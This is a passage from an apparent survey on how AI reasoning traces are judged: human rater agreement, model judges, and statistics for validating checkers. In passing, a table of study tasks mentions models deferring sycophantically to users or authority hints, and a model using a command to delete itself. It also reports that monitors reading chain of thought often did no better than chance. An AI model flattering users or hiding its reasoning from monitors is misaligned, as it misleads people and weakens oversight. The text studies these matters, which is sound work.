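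An evaluator could test a judge's openness to correction directly by pointing out in one run that clinic B costs $300 per patient, and saying in another only that a colleague disagrees with the verdict. A good judge should reconsider in the first case and hold its position in the second. If it gives way in both, it is responding to pressure. The judge's written explanation is weaker evidence because, like a trace, it may not reflect the process behind the verdict. People's explanations of their own verdicts can be unreliable too, which is a reason to test human and AI judges in the same way.

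Daniels's requirement of independence matters even more for models than for people. If one language model writes the traces, a copy of it judges them and another copy confirms that the judge's explanations are reasonable, all three may miss the same faults. The evaluator needs evidence from another source, such as verdicts from informed people or traces with known faults.

Kuhn's argument therefore does not exclude model judges, but it places the burden of proof on whoever uses one. It also gives a reason to use more than one. According to *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice*, Kuhn thought that disagreement among scientists helps science because it spreads the risk of backing the wrong theory. If every laboratory used the same judge, one model's weighting would decide all the mixed cases, and every laboratory would share its mistakes. Using several judges reduces this risk only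 if they don't all make the same mistakes.

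## What human readers detect and how far they agree

Evaluators use human readers mostly to find faults that depend on meaning, relevance or importance. A reader who knows the subject can judge these directly, whereas solvers and formal measures need someone to supply them as formulas or weights. But readers miss faults, and two good readers can disagree, so researchers have measured how often people notice faults in traces and how often they agree.

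### Five faults that call for a reader

The examples here are invented. In the first, a word changes meaning partway through a trace. A model writes that a street is unsafe because residents feel nervous crossing it, that the council must close unsafe streets, and that the council must therefore close this one. If the council's rule covers only streets with a record of injuries, the conclusion doesn't follow. A reader has to know what "unsafe" means in the rule to notice this. A solver would accept the argument if the translation used one symbol for both meanings.

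A model can also apply a standard to only one option. For example, a model comparing two job applicants might reject Ana because she has never managed a team, then recommend Ben for his technical skill. If Ben has never managed a team either, the model has held only Ana to that standard. To detect this, the reader needs to know Ben's record, which may appear in the question but not in the trace, and whether something justifies the difference, such as Ben working alone.

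Sometimes a model mentions a consideration but gives it too little weight. For example, a model choosing a restaurant for six friends might mention that one of them has a severe peanut allergy, then pick a place that cooks with peanuts because it is five minutes closer. No sentence contradicts another, so to notice the fault, the reader has to know that the allergy can kill and that five minutes hardly matters. Most adults know this, but it might take a pharmacist to notice the same fault in a trace about drug doses.

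Missing premises are harder to detect because people normally leave some premises unstated. "It's raining, so take an umbrella" omits the premise that the person wants to stay dry, which is reasonable to assume. "She has a headache, so she should take aspirin" omits the premise that aspirin is safe for her, which is false if she has a bleeding disorder. To judge whether the omission matters, a reader has to know when aspirin is unsafe and enough about the patient to tell whether any of those conditions applies.

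Finally, a model may change its approach. For example, it may start estimating a house's heating costs from last year's bills, then abandon them and use the floor area instead. The switch is justified if the house stood empty for most of last year, but suspicious if the only problem with the bills was that they gave a higher figure than the user hoped for. The reader has to know what each method is good for and check whether the model still relies on a result from the abandoned method.

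### What two readers would cite in the clinic trace

Suppose two experienced grant officers read the trace that recommends clinic B. The first calls the recommendation a reversal. She points out that the sentence "Cost per patient should decide" comes after the remark about remoteness and just before "So". In her view, the model considered remoteness and then settled on cost, so it should have recommended A.

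The second officer thinks the recommendation is acceptable but badly explained. He cites the phrase "which matters greatly" and argues that a writer who thought cost overrode everything would have had no reason to include it. In his own work he compares costs only among clinics that the same patients can reach, so he reads the sentence about cost as a rule for comparing clinics that are otherwise alike.

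Both officers accept that $250 should be $300, and neither has misread a word. But each relies on an assumption from outside the text. She assumes that the last principle a writer states is the one they settled on, and he assumes that the model follows the practice of his field. More text could change either officer's mind. If the full trace contained the words "leaving remoteness aside", he would have to reconsider, and the words "between comparable clinics" would count against her reading.

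The two readers would agree on less demanding questions. Both would send the trace back for a clearer explanation and would recognise it as an attempt to advise the donor.

### Agreement on coarse and fine questions

Aggarwal, Mishra and Awekar (2026), in *Evaluating Inter-Model Reasoning Transfer*, asked annotators a question of the last kind. To test whether one model's flawed reasoning misleads another, the researchers had four models rewrite their own traces to include a fatal logical error while keeping the length and tone. Two people compared 1,000 of the rewritten traces with the originals and judged whether each was coherent. A trace counted as coherent if it was a recognisable attempt to solve the question, even with bad logic or wrong numbers, and as incoherent only if it was unreadable, unrelated to the question or gibberish.

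The two annotators reached a kappa of 0.93. Kappa is 0 if two raters agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they always agree. About a quarter of the traces were incoherent, so this kappa implies the annotators gave the same label to roughly 97% of all traces. A small language model, Gemini Flash-Lite, reached a kappa of 0.82 with one annotator and 0.85 with the other.

Agreement was so high partly because the definition left annotators little to disagree about. A trace can be coherent by this standard even if it adds two numbers where it should multiply them, and the clinic trace is coherent too. The annotators never had to decide whether a premise was safe to assume or whether a consideration had enough weight.

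Agreement was lower in *MoReBench* (2025), a collection of moral dilemmas with criteria for good reasoning about each. For 100 of the dilemmas, two experts independently judged whether responses from three models met each criterion, and they reached a kappa of 0.75. That is still high, but each criterion covers a single point, and its writer was told to make it objective. Experts would probably agree less about a response's overall coherence.

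Annotators can agree closely even on fine distinctions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), pairs of annotators checked explanations written by models for omissions, contradictions and hallucinations (invented details), and agreed with kappas of 0.84 to 0.87. But confirming a fault is easier than finding one without help, and the annotators mostly had to confirm that a text contained a fault the researchers had put there, or that it contained none. In the remaining case, they reviewed labels that a model had already assigned.

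At the other extreme, Sohl-Dickstein's raters differed widely about coherence, perhaps because they understood the question differently. How clearly an evaluator defines a question may therefore matter as much as how fine-grained it is. The kappas above come from different texts with different mixes of labels, so small differences between them mean little.

### Omissions are hard to notice

Park and colleagues also tested people who didn't know what to look for. They recruited 800 crowd workers and showed each one a picture, a short description of a social situation, and a model's verdict, with its reasoning, on whether someone's conduct was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the researchers had edited the rest to contain one kind of fault. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", then rated their agreement with the verdict and their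 trust in the model.

| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 2.22 |

Readers can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences, but an omission leaves no text to point to. Participants may be even worse at detecting omissions than 39.4% suggests, because 15.5% of them reported an error in sound reasoning, so some of the correct reports were probably lucky. But Park and colleagues note that participants may have considered some missing steps too obvious to mention. If those steps were obvious, the study counted reasonable judgements about what is safe to assume as failures.

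Participants were less likely to report an error when the reasoning used confident phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that". With this wording, 40.5% reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording such as "might" and "perhaps". These percentages seem to include responses to reasoning without errors, so part of the drop could be fewer false alarms, but the effect was largest for omissions. The wording had no clear effect on trust or agreement.

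People who agreed with the verdict also reported fewer errors, with a correlation of −0.29. Agreement may have made them less careful. But they answered the question about errors first, so noticing an error may have made them less likely to agree. Participants who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23.

Six models given the same task had a similar weakness, detecting 70–94% of contradictions but only 30–68% of omissions. Their results depended heavily on the instructions. A model judge found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors and 79% when given a list of error types, wrongly flagging 20% of the sound reasoning in both cases. When told to look specifically for omissions, it found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound reasoning.

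A list of faults might have helped the crowd workers too, but Park and colleagues gave them only the general question. They describe this question as measuring the casual attention people give to explanations in ordinary use, so trained readers working through a rubric might do better.

### Long traces and where readers look

Traces from reasoning models can run to over a hundred steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, asked nine experienced users of such models to find the errors in a trace and explain what caused them. One participant first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another concentrated on key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Several complained that the trace was too long. Four said they couldn't follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions when the model corrected itself,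 branched off or went back to change something.

Nine people are too few to show how common these problems are, but the study suggests that readers might disagree because they paid attention to different parts of a trace, even if they would weigh the same evidence in the same way. An evaluator can check for this by having readers mark the sentences they based their verdicts on. Self-correction is not a fault, but if it makes readers lose track of the reasoning, they may mark a sound trace as confused.

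The participants also relied on outside help, such as web searches. Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a program that flags possible errors and draws the links between steps, so readers can see which later conclusions depend on a doubtful claim. In interviews, 16 people found it more helpful than plain text. ReasonDiag flags a factual claim even when it finds no evidence either way, and leaves the reader to decide whether the claim is wrong.

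### What readers can't learn from the text

A reader may understand a trace and still be wrong about how the model used it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people could tell which earlier sentence had influenced a later one. They removed one sentence at a time from a trace and had the model write the later sentence again, with random variation switched off. If the later sentence's meaning changed, the removed sentence had influenced it.

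Eighty people with university degrees each answered 50 questions about AI reasoning traces for school mathematics problems. Each question asked which one of four earlier sentences had influenced a later sentence. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Neither their level of education nor their experience with AI made a difference. Even when at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was right only about 40% of the time.

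In one problem, James runs 60-metre sprints, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model started planning what to work out first. The more obvious choice is the sentence that gives the length of each sprint. It does support the later sentence, but after the researchers removed it, the model could still find the length in the question. The test measures influence, which is part of faithfulness. It doesn't show how well the same people would judge coherence.

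In 2026, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues created nine tasks that also require more than understanding the text. Most use traces from the model Qwen3-32B, and the researchers established nearly all the answers by running a model many times.

| What the reader has to determine | How the researchers established the answer |
|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens? | They generated 50 continuations from the same point |
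| Will the model Gemma, after hearing repeatedly that it is wrong, use a command to delete itself? | They repeated the next turn of the conversation 30 times |
| Will this trace make the model report more or less confidence than usual? | They put the trace into 15 new conversations and compared the results with 100 ordinary ones |
| Did the model agree with the user only because the user had stated an opinion? | They ran the question 50 times with the opinion and 50 times without |
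| Did the model defer to a hint attributed to a Stanford professor? | They ran the question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without |
| Is this an answer the model rarely gives? | They compared it with about 200 other runs |
| Is this trace longer or shorter than the model's average for the question? | They compared it with 200 runs |
| How decided is the model partway through? | They interrupted it and read off the probability of each answer |
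| Which earlier sentences should a summary keep? | They deleted the others and measured how much the model's predictions changed |

*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that human reviewers and model monitors often did no better than chance on these tasks. A combination of all the automated methods beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks.

Many of the tasks are hard because their answers depend on what the model does in other runs. Qwen answers yes 77% of the time when asked whether to report a younger sibling for shoplifting. A reader who sees only one trace, in which Qwen chooses loyalty over reporting, can judge whether the reasoning supports the answer but has no direct way to know that the answer is unusual. In the task with the professor, the hint is always correct, so a reader can't detect deference by looking for a mistake. Ivanova and colleagues concede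 that some of the tasks may be impossible.

Reasoning text can contain a signal that a capable reader misses. Simple classifiers trained on earlier examples were good at predicting when Qwen would stop reasoning, but GPT-5.2, reading the same text with few or no examples, predicted nearly every time that Qwen was about to stop.

None of the nine tasks asks whether a trace is coherent, and people may be much better at judging that.

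### Turning expert judgement into criteria

Expert readers are expensive, so an evaluator may want to record their judgement in a form that others can apply. For *MoReBench*, 53 experts, most of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 moral dilemmas, with at least 20 criteria for each dilemma. In some dilemmas a person wants advice, and in others an AI system has to make the decision itself. Each criterion must be objective, specific to the dilemma and limited to a single point. The expert weights it from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A second expert reviews the list and can add or edit criteria.

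A model judge can apply the finished criteria to any number of traces. Of the judges tested, GPT-5 matched the experts' labels best, with an F1 score of 77.5 out of 100 in its weakest category. The researchers used gpt-oss-120b instead because it scored 76.3 and cost $1.91 to run, compared with $156.12 for GPT-5.

The clinic trace shows how this conversion affects a disagreement. The criteria and weights below are invented. A trace earns the points for each positive criterion it meets and each negative criterion it avoids.

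| Criterion | Weight | Does the trace meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct cost per patient for both clinics | +3 | No |
| Mentions that B's patients have no other clinic nearby | +2 | Yes |
| Explains how remoteness weighs against cost | +3 | No |
| Recommends one clinic | +1 | Yes |
| States a deciding standard and recommends against it | −2 | The grant officers disagree |

The first officer would give the trace 3 points out of 11 (27%), and the second would give it 5 (45%). They can now see that they disagree only on the last criterion, but they still have to resolve that disagreement.

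Judgements about whether a trace mentions something are the easiest to reduce to a yes or no. In MoReBench, 39% of the criteria concern identifying relevant considerations, and another 8% concern avoiding illegal or harmful advice. About a quarter concern how the considerations interact, which is closer to coherence and harder to judge with a yes or no. Models did worst on these, satisfying 47.9% on average, compared with 81.1% for avoiding harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest on them, at 26.9%. But for closed models such as Gemini, the text is usually a summary of the reasoning, and it may leave out explanations that the criteria require.

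The criteria also allow different conclusions. In a test with 30 dilemmas, experts wrote good arguments for each of two opposing choices. The arguments for the two choices scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, with no significant difference. However, this doesn't rule out bias in particular dilemmas, because biases towards opposite choices could cancel out in the averages.

MoReBench's scoring is more likely to miss how the parts of a trace fit together. The judge checks each criterion separately, so two passages can each earn points while contradicting each other. The criteria cover a shift in meaning or a double standard only if the expert thought of it when writing them, and a good point the expert didn't foresee earns nothing. MoReBench also scores traces and final answers separately, so an answer that reverses its trace could still score well.

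Longer traces have more chances to meet criteria, so the benchmark includes a second score that corrects for length. Without the correction, the largest model was not the best in any of the five families tested. Adding up points also makes serious faults look small. The weights in an average list total about 52 points, ignoring minus signs, so one critically detrimental fault lowers a trace's score by only about 6% of that total, even though a human reader might reject the trace outright for it.

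The kappa of 0.75 measures how far two experts agree that a response meets a given criterion, but not whether they would have chosen the same criteria or weights. An evaluator could test this by having two experts independently list criteria and weights for the same dilemma, then checking whether both lists rank the same traces in the same order.

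## How to validate a checker against human ratings

Evaluators also validate automated checkers against human ratings. They run a checker on traces that people have rated and measure where its results differ from the ratings.

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, April 2026) describes current practice. Its contributors work at the UK's AI Security Institute, METR and several other organisations. The guide covers transcript analysis from defining a purpose to using the results, and validation is the sixth step. Santano followed it when building the scanner for inconsistent reasoning.

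### The procedure in order

The steps below combine the guide's advice with ordinary practice in testing classifiers.

1. **Define the fault.** The definition needs examples of what counts and what doesn't, and it must say whether raters judge a step, a whole trace, or a trace with its answer. "Incoherence" alone is too loose. Dubois and colleagues list excessive length as a sign of low-level incoherence, but a long-winded trace can fit together perfectly well.
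2. **Sample traces so that rare faults appear.** If 2% of traces contain a reversal, a random sample of 200 has about four. The evaluator can add traces that the checker flagged or was unsure about, search a larger collection, or write artificial examples. The sample must also include traces the checker passed, because any faults it missed are among them.
3. **Write instructions and pilot them.** Raters try the instructions on a few dozen traces that won't be in the test, and the evaluator rewrites whatever confused them. The labels should include "none of these". As *Transect* (2026), which describes a tool for labelling agents' transcripts, points out, forcing a choice among unsuitable categories can produce labels that are consistent but wrong.
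4. **Use several independent raters.** One careful person is enough to decide whether a trace is empty, but judgements of quality need more. Raters work alone, see the traces in random order, and don't know the checker's verdicts or what result the evaluator hopes for.
5. **Settle disagreements by a rule chosen in advance.** This might be a majority vote, a discussion or a ruling by an expert. The evaluator keeps the original labels, since agreement after a discussion says little about how clear the task was.
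6. **Hold out a test set.** The evaluator uses one part of the rated traces to improve the checker and doesn't touch the rest until the checker is final. Traces that answer the same question belong in the same part, or the test will contain near-copies of what the evaluator tuned on.
7. **Compare fault by fault.** A table of human labels against the checker's labels shows which faults it misses and which it confuses. The counts matter as much as the percentages. A checker that finds 7 of 10 reversals has a recall of 70%, but its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If it finds 70 of 100, the range narrows to between 60% and 78%.

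The guide's worked example, a scanner for refusals in cybersecurity tests, is less strict than this. Only one researcher labelled the validation set, because refusal seemed relatively objective. The scanner reached an F1 score of 0.998 out of 1 on whether a model had refused. But some models had given up while claiming that the task was impossible, so the researchers widened their definition of an indirect refusal and ran the scanner on the validation set again. This second run could show that the new wording suited those transcripts, but the researchers would need new transcripts to show that it works elsewhere.

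Dubois and colleagues list the right size for a validation set as an open question.

### Undoing the effect of a lopsided sample

A sample that overrepresents faulty traces gives misleading totals unless the evaluator weights it. Suppose a checker flags 200 of 2,000 traces. Raters read 100 of the flagged traces and find 70 faulty, then read 100 of the 1,800 it passed and find 3 faulty. The checker caught 70 of the 73 faulty traces they found, which looks like a recall of 96%.

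Each flagged trace in the sample represents 2 in the collection, and each passed trace represents 18. The raters found 3 faults among the passed traces, so the checker missed an estimated 54 faulty traces in the collection. It caught about 140, which puts its recall at about 72%. If the raters had found 4 faults among the passed traces, the estimate would have been 66%. Evaluators tend to spend their raters' time on flagged traces, but the recall estimate depends heavily on the few faults found among passed ones.

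*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) uses this kind of weighting to compare scanners with human grades. It reports each scanner separately, which matters because one barely distinguished good transcripts from bad, while most of the others broadly tracked the human grades.

### What the raters and the checker may know

A comparison is fair only if the raters and the checker have the same information. If the raters read the full trace and the checker reads a summary, they may disagree only because the summary left something out. Dubois and colleagues recommend giving the checker background that the transcript lacks, such as a task's intended solution. The raters then need that background too. They also advise putting everything that defines a fault in the rubric and using the checker's prompt only for things such as output format. Otherwise, an evaluator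 could gradually change what counts as a fault for the checker while the raters still use the old definition.

The checker must not receive the rule that produced the test labels. Suppose an evaluator makes reversals by replacing the recommendation in each sound trace with an option the trace rejected. A checker prompted to look for answers that name a rejected option can score perfectly on this test, but it could still miss a reversal in which the answer names the right option and adds a condition that cancels it.

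Validation against human labels can also be circular if the raters and the checker follow the same rule. Suppose both must call a trace incoherent whenever a step lacks stated support. High agreement would show that the checker can apply this rule, but not that the rule correctly identifies incoherent traces. To test the rule, the evaluator needs informed readers to judge the same traces without it.

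Agreement with another model is no substitute for human ratings, because both models can make the same mistakes. Suppose two checkers each miss 30 of 100 faulty traces. If their mistakes are independent, they will disagree about roughly 42 of the traces and both miss about 9. But if they miss the same 30, they will never disagree about these traces, and an evaluator who looked only at disagreements would think both checkers were perfect. Dubois and colleagues suggest using several models to find unclear cases, but warn that model judges sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models.

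### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of traces that get the same label from both raters. It can be high when the raters hardly agree about faults at all. Suppose two raters label 100 traces:

| | Rater 2: coherent | Rater 2: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: coherent** | 90 | 4 |
| **Rater 1: incoherent** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 traces. But each calls 94 traces coherent and 6 incoherent, so if they had assigned those labels at random, they would still have agreed on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06, or about 88.7%. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance they cover:

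`kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)`

The raters' kappa is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. Between them they flagged ten traces, but both flagged only two of those. A checker that called every trace coherent would agree with each rater on 94 traces, more than the 92 on which the raters agree with each other, but its kappa would be 0.

Kappa measures whether two raters, or a rater and a checker, agree more often than they would by chance, given how often each uses each label. It depends on how common the faults are. If the same raters had agreed on 46 coherent and 46 incoherent traces, again with eight disagreements, kappa would be 0.84. An evaluator should therefore publish the table with kappa, and be wary of comparing kappas from collections with different fault rates.

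Krippendorff's alpha answers how reliable the labels from a whole group of raters are. It compares the disagreement among them with the disagreement that would result from pooling all their labels and handing them out at random:

`alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement`

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. For the table above, it is also about 0.29. Unlike basic kappa, it works with more than two raters and when raters skipped some traces. On an ordered scale, it can also treat a 1 and a 5 as further apart than a 4 and a 5. Weighted kappa does the same for two raters.

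If the checker gives scores instead of labels, the evaluator can use rank correlation to measure how closely its ordering of traces matches people's, from −1 for the reverse order to 1 for the same order. Rank correlation depends only on the order, so a checker that gives 1, 2 and 3 to traces that people score 3, 4 and 5 has a rank correlation of 1. That checker is good enough for choosing which traces to read first, but a rule that rejects everything it scores below 3 would reject two traces that people consider acceptable.

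"Within one point" agreement is the share of traces on which the checker's score and the human score differ by no more than one point. This is a generous standard on a five-point scale, since two raters who chose their scores at random would agree this closely 52% of the time. A checker that gave every trace a 4 would count as agreeing on every trace that people scored 3, 4 or 5.

### How far disagreement among raters limits the test

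Human labels contain mistakes, and these count against a checker even when it is right. Suppose each rater labels 90% of traces correctly and their mistakes are independent. Two raters would then agree on 82% of traces. A perfect checker would agree with a single rater on only 90%, and with the majority of three raters on about 97%. Readers therefore can't interpret a report that a checker agrees with people 85% of the time unless they also know how often people agree with one another.

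This calculation assumes that every trace has one correct label. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons that might be false. An item can be ambiguous, meaning that the context doesn't settle what someone meant, or a concept in the instructions can be vague. In the clinic trace, "cost per patient should decide" is ambiguous because it could be a strict rule or a default, while the word "perfunctory" in the instructions is vague. Better instructions can make "perfunctory" more precise, but they can't settle which reading of the cost sentence is correct.

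Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show why it is risky to make raters choose a single label when more than one is reasonable. In an invented set of 100 traces, 20 could reasonably be called either coherent or incoherent, and people tend to choose "coherent" for these. Checker A judges the 80 clear traces correctly but calls the other 20 "incoherent", so it agrees with people on 80% of the set. Checker B gets 10 of the clear traces wrong but calls the 20 ambiguous ones "coherent", so it agrees on 90%. Selecting the checker with the higher agreement would mean choosing B, although A made no mistakes.

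Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they consider reasonable. In the example, A's label would then be acceptable on all 100 traces and B's on 90. Alternatively, the evaluator can add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. If only single labels are available, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing how often people and the checker choose each label for a trace, as well as the majority choice. The evaluator can measure how often the checker chooses each label by running it several times.

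In their simulations, a decision based on one rating differed from the whole rater population's decision on 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. With a "maybe" option, one rating per item led to judges that performed as well as those chosen with three ratings and no "maybe" option. The paper's final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 real rating tasks and nine models. It reports that validation with forced choices selected judges that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with sets of acceptable labels.

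Accepting several labels makes a test easier to pass, and if raters accept every label, the test measures nothing. To guard against this, the evaluator can report how many traces had more than one acceptable label and give the checker's results separately for traces with only one. On a mixed case such as the clinic trace, the most useful result might be that the raters split evenly and the checker reported uncertainty.

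### Whether a checker can take a rater's place

None of these statistics has a natural pass mark. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) ask whether an F1 score of 0.6 would be enough to replace human raters, and find no agreed answer. They propose testing instead whether the model represents a group of raters as well as a member of that group does.

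The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares that rater and the checker with the remaining raters. Suppose two of three raters label the clinic trace a reversal, the third labels it consistent, and the checker labels it a reversal. If the test leaves out the third rater, the checker matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so the checker does better. If it leaves out one of the other two, the remaining raters disagree, so the checker and the left-out rater each match one of them. The test counts this tie in favour of both.

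Over all the traces, the evaluator works out how often the checker did at least as well as the absent rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the checker. The checker beats that rater if

`checker's share > rater's share − ε`

by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for testing several raters. It passes if it beats at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues recommend three or more raters, because with two there is no group opinion to represent. They find that 50 to 100 traces are usually enough, though a small ε may require 150.

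The allowance ε represents the time and money saved by not using people. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A checker can therefore pass without being as good as a person. If an expert did at least as well as the checker on 90% of traces, and the checker did at least as well as the expert on 75%, the gap of 0.15 would be within the 0.2 allowance and the checker would pass with enough traces. Across their ten datasets, nearly every model failed when ε was below 0.05 and nearly every model passed when it was above 0.3. Evaluators should set and justify ε before seeing the results.

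When faults are rare, a checker can also look like a good replacement for a human rater even if it never finds a fault. The checker that calls everything coherent matches each rater in the table above more often than the other rater does. Similarly, Mistral-v3 passed when rating whether summaries were consistent with their source, because people gave the top score 89% of the time and it did so about as often. Its scores across the whole dataset had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare labels more weight, and recommend testing each aspect separately. On images of skin lesions, for example, models passed on colour but did poorly on shape.

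Careless raters make the test easier to pass, because a checker needs little skill to represent the group better than they do. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask evaluators to report who the raters were and how well they agreed.

### Correcting a measured rate

Once an evaluator knows a checker's error rates, they can use them to correct its results on new traces. Suppose it flags 12% of a new collection. In validation its recall was 0.70 and its specificity, the share of sound traces that it passes, was 0.95. Some flags come from faulty traces and others from sound ones:

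`flag rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)`

Rearranging this gives

`true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)`

which is 0.07 / 0.65, or about 10.8%. In 1,000 traces, about 108 would be faulty, and the checker would flag 75 of them. It would also flag 45 of the 892 sound traces. Only 75 of its 120 flags, or about 63%, would be real.

The same recall and specificity would give the checker a much higher precision, 93%, on a test set with equal numbers of faulty and sound traces. A precision figure from a test set where faults are common therefore doesn't apply to a collection where they are rare.

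The formula comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen about screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges and shows when the uncorrected rate is too high or too low. For this checker, false alarms and missed faults cancel out if 14.3% of traces are faulty. If fewer are faulty, false alarms outnumber missed faults and the uncorrected rate is too high.

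The corrected figure is sensitive to small errors in specificity. If the true specificity were 0.90 instead of 0.95, the estimate would fall from 10.8% to 3.3%. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the error rates and the flag rate. If the validation set had 50 faulty and 100 sound traces and the evaluator then ran the checker on 1,000 new ones, the 95% interval would run from about 2% to 17%. With 100 faulty and 400 sound traces, it would run from about 6% to 15%. When faults are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the sound traces, so the evaluator should usually label more of those.

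Human ratings alone can sometimes give a more precise estimate of the rate than the checker. If raters read 150 of the new traces, chosen at random, and found 16 faulty, the interval would be about 7% to 17%, narrower than the one from the checker and 150 validation labels. Lee and colleagues work out when each approach is more precise, assuming that the checker can process unlimited traces. By their formula, a checker with recall and specificity of 90% is more precise only if between 17% and 83% of traces are faulty. They tested seven judges using a set of human votes on chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human-only evaluation, though one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. A checker can still be useful for finding individual traces that a person should read.

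### Comparing two models

The correction still works if faults are more or less common in the new collection than in the validation set. Lee and colleagues show that several other methods do not work in this case. But the correction assumes that the checker's recall and specificity are the same in both sets. They may differ if the new faults are subtler, the new traces are longer, or the validation faults were artificial.

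Correcting one model's results with another model's error rates can produce a false difference between them. Suppose 10% of traces from each of two models are faulty and the checker's recall is 0.70 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 for the first model but 0.90 for the second, whose traces are longer. The checker will flag 11.5% of the first model's traces and 16% of the second's. If the evaluator corrects both with the first model's error rates, the estimates are 10% and 16.9%, and the second model seems much less coherent. Correcting each model with its own error rates gives 10% for both.

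*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to justify using one validation set for several models. Its checklist also asks them to report the validation set's size, the judge's accuracy, whether a rate is raw or corrected, and which sources of random variation a confidence interval covers. The paper adds that when two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

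## What validation studies have found

Published validations of a checker often rely on one favorable number, such as a high correlation with other ratings. That number is useful only if the raters judged the same thing as the checker, and did so independently of it. In one study of moral reasoning, a correlation of 0.961 was almost no evidence that the metric measures coherence, as the researchers point out.

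### A rater that already had the rule

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason about 1,200 moral scenarios in four steps each. For every step, gpt-oss-120b divided 100 points among five ethical theories, including deontology (which judges actions by duties and rules), utilitarianism (by their consequences) and virtue ethics (by the character of the person acting). The dominant theory, meaning the one with the most points, changed at more than half of the transitions between steps, and only 16–18% of reasoning traces kept the same dominant theory throughout.

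The researchers combined three features into a metric called Moral Representation Consistency (MRC):

`MRC = (stability + (1 − switch rate) + (1 − entropy)) / 3`

Stability is the share of steps whose dominant theory is the trace's most common one. Entropy runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the points are spread evenly over the theories. In a trace about someone who swore at her boyfriend during a board game, the dominant theories were deontology, virtue ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics again. Its stability is 0.5 and its switch rate is 1. With an entropy of 0.95, a typical value, its MRC is (0.5 + 0 + 0.05) / 3, or about 0.18. A trace with the same entropy and no switches would have an MRC of 0.68.

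MRC does not depend on what the steps claim or on the model's final answer. A trace with appeals to consequences in all four steps could score as high as a sound trace, even if its final recommendation is the option with the worst consequences.

To test MRC, Huang and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b rate the coherence of 113 traces from 0 to 100. The ratings had a correlation of 0.961 with MRC. But the rating prompt listed the dominant theory of each step and assigned scores of 80–100 to traces that keep one theory and 20–50 to traces that switch, which is nearly what MRC computes. The same model had also supplied the labels used to calculate MRC. The prompt didn't include entropy, and the correlation for that component was only 0.436. However, entropy also varied little between traces, which tends to lower a correlation. The researchers conclude only that the model applies the labels consistently.

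The first submitted version of the paper reported a correlation of 0.715. Its code had matched ratings to traces by scenario without checking which model wrote the trace. For 61 scenarios, the rater had read the steps of two models shuffled together. Fixing this raised the correlation, but the result still doesn't test the rule because it compares the rule with itself.

### Why the human ratings don't settle it

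Three graduate assistants who had studied ethics also rated coherence, with 30 ratings each. Their averages hardly differed between the three types of trace.

| Type of trace | Average MRC | Average rating by the model | Average rating by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dominant theory throughout | 0.70 | 92.0 | 81.2 |
| Switches, then returns | 0.38 | 64.7 | 81.3 |
| Switches frequently | 0.17 | 60.4 | 81.2 |

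The human averages cover all 90 ratings, but the model's averages cover only 36, because in the other 54 cases it had rated a shuffled text or a different model's trace.

The form the assistants filled in was a poor instrument, so their ratings are weak evidence that people don't find switching incoherent and that the metric is therefore wrong. It included an instruction to lower ratings for switches and printed the type of trace above each item, but it didn't show the dominant theory of each step. The assistants had to infer the switches from the prose, whereas the model had a list of them.

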